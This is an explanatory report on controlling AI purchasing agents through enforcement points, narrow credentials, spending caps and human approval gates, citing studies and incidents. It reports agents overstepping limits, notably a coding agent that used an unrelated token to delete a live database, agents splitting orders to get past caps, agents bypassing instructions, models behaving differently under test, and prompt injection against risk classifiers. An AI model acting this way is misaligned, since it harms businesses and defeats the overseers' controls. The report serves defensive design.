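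If an agent only prepares an action and a person carries it out, the agent's errors can be reversed. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one. The same distinction applies to purchase orders, since a buyer can delete a draft at no cost. The buyer loses this safeguard by sending every draft without reading it.

OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses agents to draft memos on the source of its private banking clients' wealth but leaves the final decision to staff, according to a case study that IMDA published. The agents read clients' tax filings, company reports and other documents, then write the memo. Staff check the agents' assessment of the documents and approve the memo. The agents cannot make credit, risk or onboarding decisions.

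Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They would judge a design first by its effects on people, including their workload, awareness of the situation and skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. More automation tends to improve routine performance but can leave people less able to recover when it fails. For example, a buyer who hasn't chosen an order quantity for a year may struggle when the retailer has to stop its agent. Researchers disagree about how well models of these effects describe real workplaces.

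### How much authority to give

The six agencies take the most cautious position. In their May 2026 guidance, they recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They argue that agents can behave unexpectedly, that models may act differently during tests, and that security tools and standards for agents are still immature. Until this improves, they advise putting resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

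The agencies' restriction of agents to low-risk tasks makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent limit, since they also recommend phased deployment, in which an organisation extends an agent's access and autonomy as evaluations support it. A permanent limit would also seem inconsistent with their advice on high-impact actions. They want a person to approve such actions beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

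Tomašev and colleagues tie permission to how critical a task is and how easily it can be undone, rather than setting a general limit of this kind. An agent with evidence in its favor, such as a safety certificate or a good reputation, could hold standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to undo. For critical tasks, it would receive access only when needed and only until the task ended, with a person's approval where appropriate. The paper proposes this design but does not test it. Much of the paper concerns future markets in which agents bid for work, but a retailer could use the permission scheme on its own.

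IMDA asks organisations to weigh an agent's risks against its benefits and to judge whether they can accept the risk left after precautions. Its framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA suggests human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It lists payments as irreversible, so a strict reading would require approval for every order the agent paid for. Elsewhere it describes requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, which is closer to the expected-cost rule.

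Suppliers of agent software also favour sorting actions by risk. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, tells an operator about medium-risk ones as it proceeds, and waits for approval of high-risk or irreversible ones. AWS argues that treating every action alike either slows routine work or lets dangerous actions through.

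Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, uses a similar scheme, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. It replaced its IT help-desk system with an agent and scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

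Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates. The company also treats all its fully automated requests as reversible, which is doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it back, but any data the impostor has copied stays exposed.

All these positions would let an agent make low-stakes, reversible decisions and would keep a person involved in high-stakes, irreversible ones. They differ mainly on the decisions in between. Some companies have gone well beyond any of them, such as those in EY's survey that let agents sign contracts. The best argument for automating more is that people's time is expensive and they also make mistakes, so keeping a decision with a person is not automatically safer.

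The agencies' caution is most persuasive where an attacker could profit, as in their example of a hijacked procurement agent. An attacker who finds a weakness will use it repeatedly and aim for the most valuable transactions, so the error rate in normal operation is a poor guide to the danger. The retailer can estimate the costs of ordinary purchasing mistakes, so it has less reason to restrict the agent to the lowest-risk tasks on their account.

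### A decision register for the retailer

A decision register is a written list of decisions and who may take each one. The sample below uses invented figures and assumes that reviewers catch 70% of errors. The value of a review is p × q × L.

| Decision | How often | p | L | Value of review | Cost of review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder a stocked item in the usual quantity | 20,000 a day | 0.5% | $60 | $0.21 | $2 | Agent |
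| Use another approved supplier when the usual one has no stock | 50 a day | 2% | $150 | $2.10 | $4 | Agent, which notifies a buyer |
| Order more than three times the usual quantity | 100 a day | 5% | $900 | $31.50 | $4 | Agent proposes, buyer approves |
| Place the first order for a product in a new pack size | 40 a day | 4% | $495 | $13.86 | $5 | Agent proposes, buyer approves |
| Cancel an order that the supplier is already preparing | 10 a day | 5% | $50 | $1.75 | $4 | Agent proposes, buyer approves |
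| Add a new product to the range | 5 a day | 10% | $3,000 | $210 | $20 | Agent proposes, buyer approves |
| Accept a new supplier | 2 a week | 3% | $40,000 | $840 | $50 | Agent compares offers, head of purchasing decides |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 3 a month | Unknown | $250,000 | Unknown | $30 | Finance staff only |

Two entries depart from the rule. A buyer approves late cancellations even though the review costs more than it saves the retailer, because the supplier would bear most of the harm. The agent has no access to bank details, because a fraudster who persuaded it to change a supplier's details could divert every later payment meant for that supplier. The cost of a single error is enough to justify reviewing the new pack size under the rule, and that error could also repeat on every later order.

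The reviews in this register cost about $750 a day, or 19 hours of staff time, compared with $40,000 for reviewing every line. Each entry should also record where its estimates came from and when the owner will next check them, because a model update can change an agent's error rate and a supplier can change its cancellation terms.

Anything that the register doesn't cover should go to a person, since an agent will sometimes attempt something that nobody listed.

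The agent should not choose which entry applies to its own orders. During the pack fault, it would classify each wrong order as routine and skip the approval. The purchasing system can instead compare the line's $1,800 price with the usual $150 and hold the order for a buyer, regardless of how the agent classified it.

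## Setting limits the agent cannot override

The head of purchasing could try to prevent oversized orders by instructing the agent never to order more than three times a product's usual quantity. During the pack fault, the agent would follow this rule and still order 12 times too much, because it reads each pack as a single bottle. Catching the error requires a separate program that counts in packs, as the supplier does.

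### Why an instruction is not a limit

A model processes its instructions as text, along with the rest of its input. It usually follows them, but nothing forces it to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. If the agent's tools accept any well-formed request, bypassing an instruction produces no error message.

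Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested agents on simulated airline customer-service tasks. The agents had a written policy on cancellations, baggage and passenger changes, but their tools did not enforce it. The cancellation tool, for instance, cancelled any existing booking, whatever the fare rules. An agent using GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, succeeded in 29.6% of 250 runs. In 78% of the failures, the airline's database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

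The researchers then added four small programs that read the database before each change and blocked changes that broke the policy. Success rose to 42.0%, and a larger set of new runs showed almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In one task, a customer gave false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbade. Agents without the checks handled this correctly at most once in 16 attempts. Agents with them did so every time, because the program checked the booking rather than relying on what the customer said.

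The checks varied in quality. The cancellation check blocked 161 requests, all correctly, and accounted for most of the gain. The baggage check blocked 42 changes, 40 of which the agent should have made. In a second simulation, where a retailer's tools already refused forbidden changes, extra checks brought no improvement. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) also measured similar checks on the same family of tasks and found no significant effect.

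It is therefore uncertain whether outside checks help an agent finish more of its work. The case for using them as limits is stronger, because a correctly written check blocks a forbidden action whenever it applies, however the model has interpreted its instructions. This only works for rules that a program can check against the request and the records, so a rule like "Do not order too much" first has to be rewritten as a numerical limit.

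### How an enforcement point works

An enforcement point is a check outside the agent that every action must pass before it takes effect. The retailer could run one as a separate program in front of its purchasing system or build the rules into the purchasing system itself. An order would go through these steps:

1. The agent proposes an order, with a product, quantity, supplier and delivery address.
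2. The program establishes which agent is asking from the credential on the connection. Oswal and Cadeddu warn against relying on a name inside the message, because the agent could then choose its own identity.
3. The program checks that this agent may order this kind of product from this supplier.
4. It calculates the order's size and cost from the supplier's pack sizes and prices, without using the agent's own figures, and compares them with the caps.
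5. It adds the order to the running totals for the product, the supplier and the company, and compares those with their ceilings.
6. It allows the order, holds it for a person or refuses it, and records the decision.

The program should refuse anything that no rule permits. Oswal and Cadeddu's system also lists each unknown action it refuses, so the operator can decide whether to write a rule for it. The program must also reserve an order's cost in the running totals before sending the order on. Otherwise, several orders that arrive together could each appear to be within a limit but exceed it in total.

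In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the enforcement point returns its decision to the agent, which then proceeds or stops. If the agent also holds a working key to the purchasing system, a faulty or hijacked agent could ignore a refusal. It is safer if only the enforcement point holds that key and sends approved orders itself.

The designs also differ in what happens when the check breaks down. Reddy and colleagues let an action through if their program crashed, to avoid blocking good changes. Oswal and Cadeddu refuse everything, and accept that an outage in the checking system stops every agent that depends on it. For the retailer, an hour's outage would delay about 833 order lines, most of which can wait. Refusing is the better choice here, because letting them through would remove every limit when something has already gone wrong.

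Checking takes little time. The prototype in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) reaches each decision in under 10 milliseconds. At that speed, checking all 20,000 daily lines would add less than three and a half minutes of waiting a day.

### Every call and every route

An action that was acceptable in the morning may no longer be acceptable by the afternoon if the running totals have grown or someone has changed the agent's permissions. The six agencies give the example of an agent that sorts customer-support requests. The organisation grants it broad access at start-up, and the system keeps reusing that approval. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can then call sensitive account functions that should require a new check each time, and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

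The check must also cover every way of reaching the business system. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as calling a tool over the network, starting another program or opening its own connection. A gateway that inspects calls to network tools can be relied on to check only one of them. In the paper's test of a gateway combined with the agent program's own permission checks, all seven tool calls were checked, but the other eight actions, including file writes and direct network connections, took effect unchecked.

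Monitoring inside the operating system can cover most of the routes, but it records file names and network addresses, not the contents of an order, so it could not distinguish one pack of shampoo from 12. The retailer can avoid much of this difficulty by placing its check at the purchasing system, where all the routes to a purchase order meet. It then has to block purchases that bypass that system, such as those made by emailing a supplier, using a supplier's website with a saved company card or signing in as a buyer.

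### What an over-broad credential allows

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026 to an agent that found such a route. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the company was using Cursor, a programming agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, where developers can test changes safely, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found a suitable token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which held PocketOS's customers' data, with a single request.

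Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said the company had given the agent explicit safety rules. According to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, PocketOS had created the token for routine command-line work and did not know it could reach the live system. In Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered narrower tokens, down to a single environment within one project, but he concedes that its set-up process did not make the choice obvious.

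The backups disappeared too, because Railway stored them on the same volume. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that PocketOS's next most recent copy was three months old. Railway later recovered the data. At the time, Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

PocketOS had never meant the agent to use this token, so restricting the agent's own credentials would not have been enough. The company also needed to restrict every other credential the agent could find, or move it out of reach. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the live volume. A gateway in front of the agent's approved tools would probably have missed the request, which went directly to Railway's API.

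The agencies' hypothetical procurement agent, which an attacker exploits through a minor tool, has a similar weakness. The organisation gave the agent broad access for convenience and reviewed its permissions only at deployment. The agencies call this kind of attack a "confused deputy", in which someone with little authority gets a trusted program to use its greater authority for them. The attacker would gain far less if the agent could draft contracts but not alter signed ones, and request payments but not approve them.

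The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, listing them in a registry, and refusing any agent or key that is not listed. If the retailer's ordering agent shared a key with an agent that sets prices, the purchasing system could not apply different limits to the two. Each key should also allow only the access needed for the agent's current task. The retailer's agent needs to read stock levels and create purchase orders with approved suppliers, but it does not need to open payroll or the suppliers' bank details. *ActGov* (2026) applies this idea to individual tool calls, permitting each one only if it falls within the minimum permissions for the task and breaks no security rule.

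Credentials should also expire quickly. Oswal and Cadeddu's last for minutes, and the agencies want them to expire when the job ends. In an October 2026 theft at the cloud host Railway, attackers decrypted stored settings from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces, about 100,000, according to Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) in *Incident Report*. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that the attackers took customers' keys to AI services, and that the stolen keys led to about $740,000 of unauthorised use. Keys that expired within minutes or had a spending cap would have been much less useful to the attackers.

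However, short-lived credentials do not protect the retailer from its own faulty agent. An agent in good standing renews its credential whenever the old one expires, so it would place the wrong orders with valid ones.

### Separate duties and narrower delegation

Many companies don't allow the person who orders goods to also confirm their arrival and approve the invoice. The same rule suits agents. If one agent did all three jobs, an attacker who controlled it could order from a fake supplier, report a delivery that never came and approve the payment.

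Separation of duties alone would not catch the pack fault. The agent orders 12 packs, the warehouse receives 12 packs and the supplier bills for 12, so all three records match. To catch it, the warehouse would have to compare the delivery with what the shop needed.

The agent should also be unable to change the data its limits depend on. If it could edit pack sizes in the product catalogue, it could make the enforcement point also count 12 packs as 12 bottles. The agencies apply the same principle to permissions and logs, saying that an agent should not be able to raise its own privileges or have write access to its logs.

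An agent that starts other agents can pass on authority, and needs limits on how much. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that each agent in a chain hold less authority than the one that started it. If A₁ is the set of actions open to the first agent, A₂ the set it passes to the second, and so on, then

effective authority of agent n = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

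The last agent in the chain can therefore do only what every agent before it could also do, and only until the first permission in the chain expires. Suppose the retailer's ordering agent starts a sub-agent to buy drinks until 6 p.m. If the sub-agent starts a third agent and tells it to buy cleaning products, the enforcement point refuses the order, because the sub-agent itself may buy only drinks.

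Sub-agents' orders should also count towards one shared spending ceiling, because the formula restricts what each agent may do but not how much they do together. Without this rule, five sub-agents that each had a $90,000 ceiling with the same supplier could spend $450,000 there.

Some harm also comes from a series of actions that are each acceptable alone. Tallam's example is an agent that reads confidential material and later sends a message outside the company. The enforcement point can block the second action only if it has a record of the first. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) likewise argues that most existing defences check one call or one prompt at a time, and examines rules that cover a whole sequence. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends such rules across several agents, so that a decision about one can depend on information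 from another.

### The retailer's caps and ceilings

Suppose the 400 lines in the pack fault are all that the retailer buys from that supplier. The fault raises their cost from $60,000 a day to $720,000, and the retailer's total spending from $3.0 million a day to $3.66 million. The table compares three limits, each starting from a count of zero when the fault begins.

| Limit | When it takes effect | Excess orders by then | Other orders it stops |
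|---|---|---|---|
| $3.3 million a day for the whole company | After 21.6 hours | About $595,000 | All of them, for the rest of the day |
| $90,000 a day for this supplier | After 3 hours | $82,500 | None from other suppliers |
| Three times the item's usual order | At the first faulty line | None | About 100 unusually large but genuine orders a day |

The company-wide ceiling is only 10% above normal spending, but the fault adds just 22% to the total, so the ceiling doesn't take effect until the last 2.4 hours of the day. It then stops about 2,000 lines, nearly all of them correct. The supplier's ceiling is higher, at 50% above normal, but it takes effect in a seventh of the time because the fault multiplies that supplier's total by 12. The cap on individual lines is the loosest limit, yet it catches every faulty line. It holds about 17 of them an hour for a buyer, who could still approve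 them by mistake.

A daily total can also miss a fault that starts late in the day. If the fault starts at 6 p.m., as in the earlier example, the company's total reaches only $3.165 million by midnight and then resets to zero, so the first evening passes without any sign of trouble. A rolling 24-hour total avoids this problem. It reaches the ceiling once excess orders equal the gap between the ceiling and normal spending, which is $300,000 for the company and $30,000 for the supplier. The supplier's ceiling would then take effect after about 65 minutes. With either method, ordering should resume only when a person allows it. If ordering resumed automatically when a daily ceiling reset overnight, the fault would add another $82,500 the next day.

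A rate limit would not catch the pack fault, which leaves the number of lines unchanged. It is only a weak defence against an agent stuck in a loop. The retailer's agent places about 14 lines a minute on average. If the limit were twice that, a runaway agent could duplicate every order, at a cost of $125,000 an hour. A rule that holds a second order for the same product and shop on the same day would catch the duplicates much sooner.

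The retailer needs several of these limits because each deals with different errors. A list of approved suppliers would block a purchase from an impostor but not the pack fault, which involves a supplier the retailer knows well. The company-wide ceiling would take effect too late to stop the pack fault, but it would limit the damage from many small errors spread across hundreds of suppliers.

### How caps fail

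The simplest way past a cap is to split an order. If the enforcement point holds an order for 12 packs, the agent may try four orders of three packs, each exactly at the limit. It may do this without intending to cheat, because agents commonly respond to a refusal by trying another way. Applying the cap to a running total for each product and shop would prevent this. Automatically cutting an oversized order down to the limit would be a poor alternative, because the shop would get three packs, or 36 bottles, when it needed 12 bottles.

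Seasonal peaks cause the opposite problem. If December spending rises by 40%, the company reaches its $3.3 million ceiling before 7 p.m. every day, and shops go without stock they need. Somebody then raises the ceiling and may forget to lower it in January. The owner should instead schedule each increase with an end date and base it on the previous year's sales. The owner should not base limits on the agent's own forecast, because an overestimate would raise both the orders and the ceiling.

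Dollar limits are unreliable when the mistake is about units. A flat cap of $1,000 per line stops an order that should cost $150 but costs $1,800 because of a 12-fold error. The same error on an $80 line brings it to $960, which passes. The problem is worse if the enforcement point relies on the agent's arithmetic, because the $1,800 order then appears to cost $150 and passes every dollar limit, while the supplier prepares 12 times as much. A quantity limit can fail in the same way if the usual order is recorded as 12 bottles and the new one as 12 packs, so the program has to convert both to the same unit before comparing them.

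The usual quantity can also drift. Suppose the retailer calculates it as the average of the last ten orders, which were one pack each. If buyers wrongly approve three faulty orders of 12 packs, the average rises to 4.3 and the cap to 12.9, so the fourth faulty order passes without a hold. The median, or middle value, of the last ten orders would still be one pack. New products have no usual quantity, so their first orders should go to a buyer.

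None of these caps stops the agent from ordering too little. If a supplier switched from packs to single bottles and the agent kept ordering "1", shops would run out of shampoo even though every order was well within the caps. The retailer could also set a minimum and hold any order far below the usual quantity.

### The 2026 proposals compared

The proposals for governing agents at run time all place the check between the agent's decision and its effect. They differ in the rules they can apply and in how thoroughly they have been tested.

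| Proposal | What it enforces | How its authors tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Oswal and Cadeddu | Proven identity and rules about each action's details | A few private pilots, with no measured outcomes |
| Joshi and colleagues | Permissions, prohibitions and duties, including for messages between agents | A prototype, with simulated credential checks |
| Tallam | Authority that narrows with each delegation, and rules that depend on earlier actions | Trials of the decision-making core, but no benchmark with live agents |
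| Reddy and colleagues | Policy rules that a program can check against a database | Live agents on simulated customer-service tasks |
| *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* | Rules about sequences of actions | Replays of recorded agent behaviour |

Only Reddy and colleagues show what happened to the agents' work. The speed figures from Joshi and colleagues and from Tallam, whose core decides in microseconds, show that checks need not slow an agent down much, but they are little help in estimating how many losses the checks would prevent in a real business. Replaying recorded actions can show which ones a rule would have caught, but not what the agent would have tried next.

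The retailer's register lets the agent switch to another approved supplier if it notifies a buyer. The duties in Joshi and colleagues' system would suit this condition. However, their prototype gives the duty to the agent as text and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. A simpler option is that the retailer could have the purchasing system send the notice.

More elaborate rules also create more opportunities for error. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a program that always gives the same answer can still give the wrong one, and recommends testing the rules themselves, including with scenarios that other people have written. The retailer could run its caps against last year's orders and count how many genuine ones they would have held. It could then multiply some of the quantities by 12 and check that the caps hold those orders.

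Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that their full architecture requires an extra component to manage each agent's identity, and that the first agent takes several times as much code as one without these controls. They consider simpler checks sufficient when an agent has a short, fixed list of actions, deals with no outside parties and never has to prove to anyone else what it did. The retailer's agent does deal with outside suppliers, but its few kinds of action all end in one purchasing system. Caps in that system and a narrow credential would give the retailer most of the protection it needs before it buys a separate governance product.

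## Placing human approval where it catches errors

A buyer who spends two minutes on each order line, a minute less than the earlier estimate, can check 240 lines in an eight-hour day. The retailer's agent places 20,000 lines a day, so checking all of them would take about 83 buyers. Checking 1% would take one buyer less than seven hours. The retailer can therefore put only a small share of its order lines through an approval gate, where an action waits until a person accepts or rejects it.

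### Choosing which orders to hold

The simplest method is to hold an order if it is unusually large or new in some way. The retailer's decision register includes this rule, and about 155 orders a day go to buyers as a result. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends using fixed logic to make this choice. A model that reads the same emails and web pages as the agent would be open to prompt injection and might classify a dangerous request as low-risk.

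The register's quantity rule would hold every line in the pack fault, but fixed rules cover only errors that somebody foresaw. If the agent ordered dog shampoo instead of baby shampoo, in the usual quantity and from the usual supplier, no rule in the register would hold the order.

The agent can also ask for help when it is unsure, which works best when its instructions are vague. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of the 203 developers it surveyed, all of whom use coding agents, wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous. But an agent that is confident and wrong, like the retailer's during the pack fault, doesn't ask. The developers' most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests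 whether a monitor can find important choices an agent made without raising them with its user.

A second model can judge each action instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the programming agent's riskier actions before they take effect. It makes a quick first pass, then checks again whatever it flagged. In tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and their agents, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

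At the same false-alarm rate, a classifier would needlessly hold 80 of the retailer's orders a day. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests a supervising model that decides whether to intervene before each irreversible action in a simulated back office, and lowers its score for interrupting an agent that would have succeeded. The retailer's second model would also need the supplier's pack sizes from the catalogue to avoid repeating the agent's mistake. Anthropic's classifier never sees the agent's explanations, so they cannot lead it to a bad decision.

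Random samples don't depend on anyone's guess about what will go wrong, so they could catch both the dog shampoo and the pack fault. A 1% sample contains 200 lines a day, including about four of the 400 faulty ones. Holding those four prevents very little loss directly, but recognising one could expose the whole fault. The reviewer would wait six hours on average for a faulty line, and the excess would reach $165,000 by then. If the reviewer recognised only one faulty line in seven, the average wait would be 42 hours and the excess would reach $1.16 million. A 1% sample would probably miss a single disastrous order.

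The retailer could hold orders for approval under the register's rules and add a 1% sample of the rest, which would also provide evidence of the agent's reliability. Reviewing both groups would take about 26 hours of buyers' time a day, the work of a little over three people.

### How well people review

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) demonstrated it in a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. They missed events the aid didn't flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them.

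Approval fatigue makes this worse, as people pay less attention the more requests they see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in a test environment and approved or rejected its commands. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it, whereas the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

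Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with its classifier, and the testers had little to lose because the code was not their own. People protecting their own systems may well have a higher catch rate. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which proves little by itself because most of the requests are probably safe. But Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission requests or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. If a retailer asks its buyers for approval too often, they too could start looking for a setting that approves everything.

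People approve questionable actions even when they see few requests, so fatigue is only part of the explanation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements for supervising an agent. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised it through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

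| Arrangement | Requests per person | Share of the seven actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model passes doubtful actions to the person | 10 | 54% |
| The person sets rules beforehand: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% |

In the second arrangement, the model correctly referred all seven actions to people, who then approved almost half of them. In the third, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and later approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Some of these approvals were probably differences of opinion, since a call to the airport to confirm a flight is outside the task but could be welcome. Even so, the results suggest that if the head of purchasing already knows an agent should never do something, banning it is safer than requiring approval.

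People who review some of an agent's actions carefully may approve others without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one other type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share was higher among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). Heavier use of agents did not fully explain this gap, though the survey relies on developers' accounts of their own habits. Warning buyers about the danger is therefore unlikely to be enough to ensure close review.

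People notice problems more readily when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that made an automatic check fail, but they often missed faults in code that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident. The pack fault also causes no visible failure.

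These findings cast doubt on the 70% catch rate used in the retailer's register. If buyers caught only 13.6% of errors, reviewing a product's first order in a new pack size would cost $5 and save only $2.69. Reviewing a new supplier would still be worthwhile, because it would cost $50 and save $163.

The retailer can use Anthropic's method to measure its own catch rate. It could add two fake faulty orders a day to the buyers' queue and block them from reaching a supplier even if a buyer approved them. If buyers caught 42 of 60 in a month, their catch rate would be 70%, give or take about 12 percentage points.

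### Writing a usable approval request

AWS advises giving reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences. However, a sensible explanation can make a wrong action look right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking the work of an agent that uses websites. In the first, one participant believed the agent's log when it said three items had been added to a shopping cart, although the cart held only two. In a later study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

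The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement, but it gives little support to the idea that better explanations will fix human review.

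An approval request should therefore take its facts from the purchasing system and the supplier's catalogue, and put the agent's explanation below them. It should also include something to compare the order with. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who looked at diffs, which show the changes between old and new code, were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review. A buyer can similarly compare the order with the usual quantity.

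The request for one of the faulty shampoo orders might contain the following.

| Item | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Order 12 packs of shampoo (144 bottles) for $1,800 |
| Usual order | 1 pack (12 bottles) for $150 |
| Why the system held it | **12 times the usual quantity.** Orders above 3 times need approval |
| Stock and sales | 4 bottles left; the shop sells about 12 a month, so this order would last a year |
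| Agent's explanation, unchecked | "The shop needs 12 bottles" |
| What the retailer cannot undo | The supplier may pack within six hours, and the retailer must then return or resell any surplus |
| Related orders | 16 others from this supplier in the past hour, all 12 times the usual quantity |
| If nobody answers by 4 p.m. | The system orders the usual 1 pack |
| Choices | Change to 1 pack; approve 12 packs; reject; reject all 17 and alert the head of purchasing |

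Showing both packs and bottles exposes the contradiction that a bare "12" would hide.

The line about related orders also saves time. The fault would add 400 requests a day to the usual 155, and reviewing them at six minutes each would take another 40 hours. A buyer who sees the pattern can deal with them together. AWS also suggests watching the length of the approval queue, which in this case would more than triple.

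Buyers will not want to keep approving the same reasonable order. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations if they are narrow, easy to withdraw and open to audit. During a heatwave, for instance, a buyer could allow up to 60 cases of bottled water per shop until Sunday. A standing approval for all large orders would let the pack fault through.

The system should record when each approval request arrived, who answered it and when. These records can be used to spot a buyer who approves a string of complicated orders in three seconds each without really reviewing them.

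### When nobody answers

Requests also arrive when no buyer is at work. Suppose each request has a four-hour time limit, the pack fault begins at 6 p.m. on Friday, and buyers return at 8 a.m. on Monday. The retailer could set the system to refuse the order when time runs out, keep waiting, or place it without approval.

| When time runs out | Faulty orders | Genuine large orders |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | None reach the supplier | About 240 fail, and some shops may run short |
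| Keep waiting | None reach the supplier, but more than 1,000 are in the queue on Monday | About 260 wait in the same queue, with stock figures that are out of date |
| Proceed | $1.6 million of excess orders reach the supplier | All go out four hours late |

If the agent proceeds when no one responds, the approval gate merely delays the action. That makes sense only if an error would cost little, and then the retailer could notify a buyer instead of requiring approval. Waiting prevents the loss but leaves nearly 1,300 requests for Monday. Reviewing them would take about 129 hours, so buyers would be tempted to approve them in bulk. AWS considers waiting without a time limit a design mistake. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer and then falling back on a safe default, which usually means blocking the action.

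For large orders, a better default is to refuse the unusual quantity and send the usual one, calculated from past orders without using the agent's figures. A shop affected by the fault would then get the single pack it needed, and a shop that did need the larger quantity would get at least some stock. This default wouldn't suit every entry in the register. For example, if the request is to cancel an order the supplier is already preparing, refusal means the goods will arrive and the retailer must pay for them. The head of purchasing should choose a default for each type of decision in advance.

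The agent may resubmit a refused order. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Similarly, after three refusals for a product, the retailer could stop accepting the agent's orders for it until a buyer has reviewed the refusals. A gate holds only the action in question, so the agent's other orders continue.

### What the EU AI Act requires

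The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

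- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Deployers also have duties under Article 26, reproduced in *Obligations of providers and deployers*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a company, this means reviewers need enough time and the power to refuse approval. The requirement to keep people aware of automation bias may achieve less, because the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of problems with agents were no more careful.

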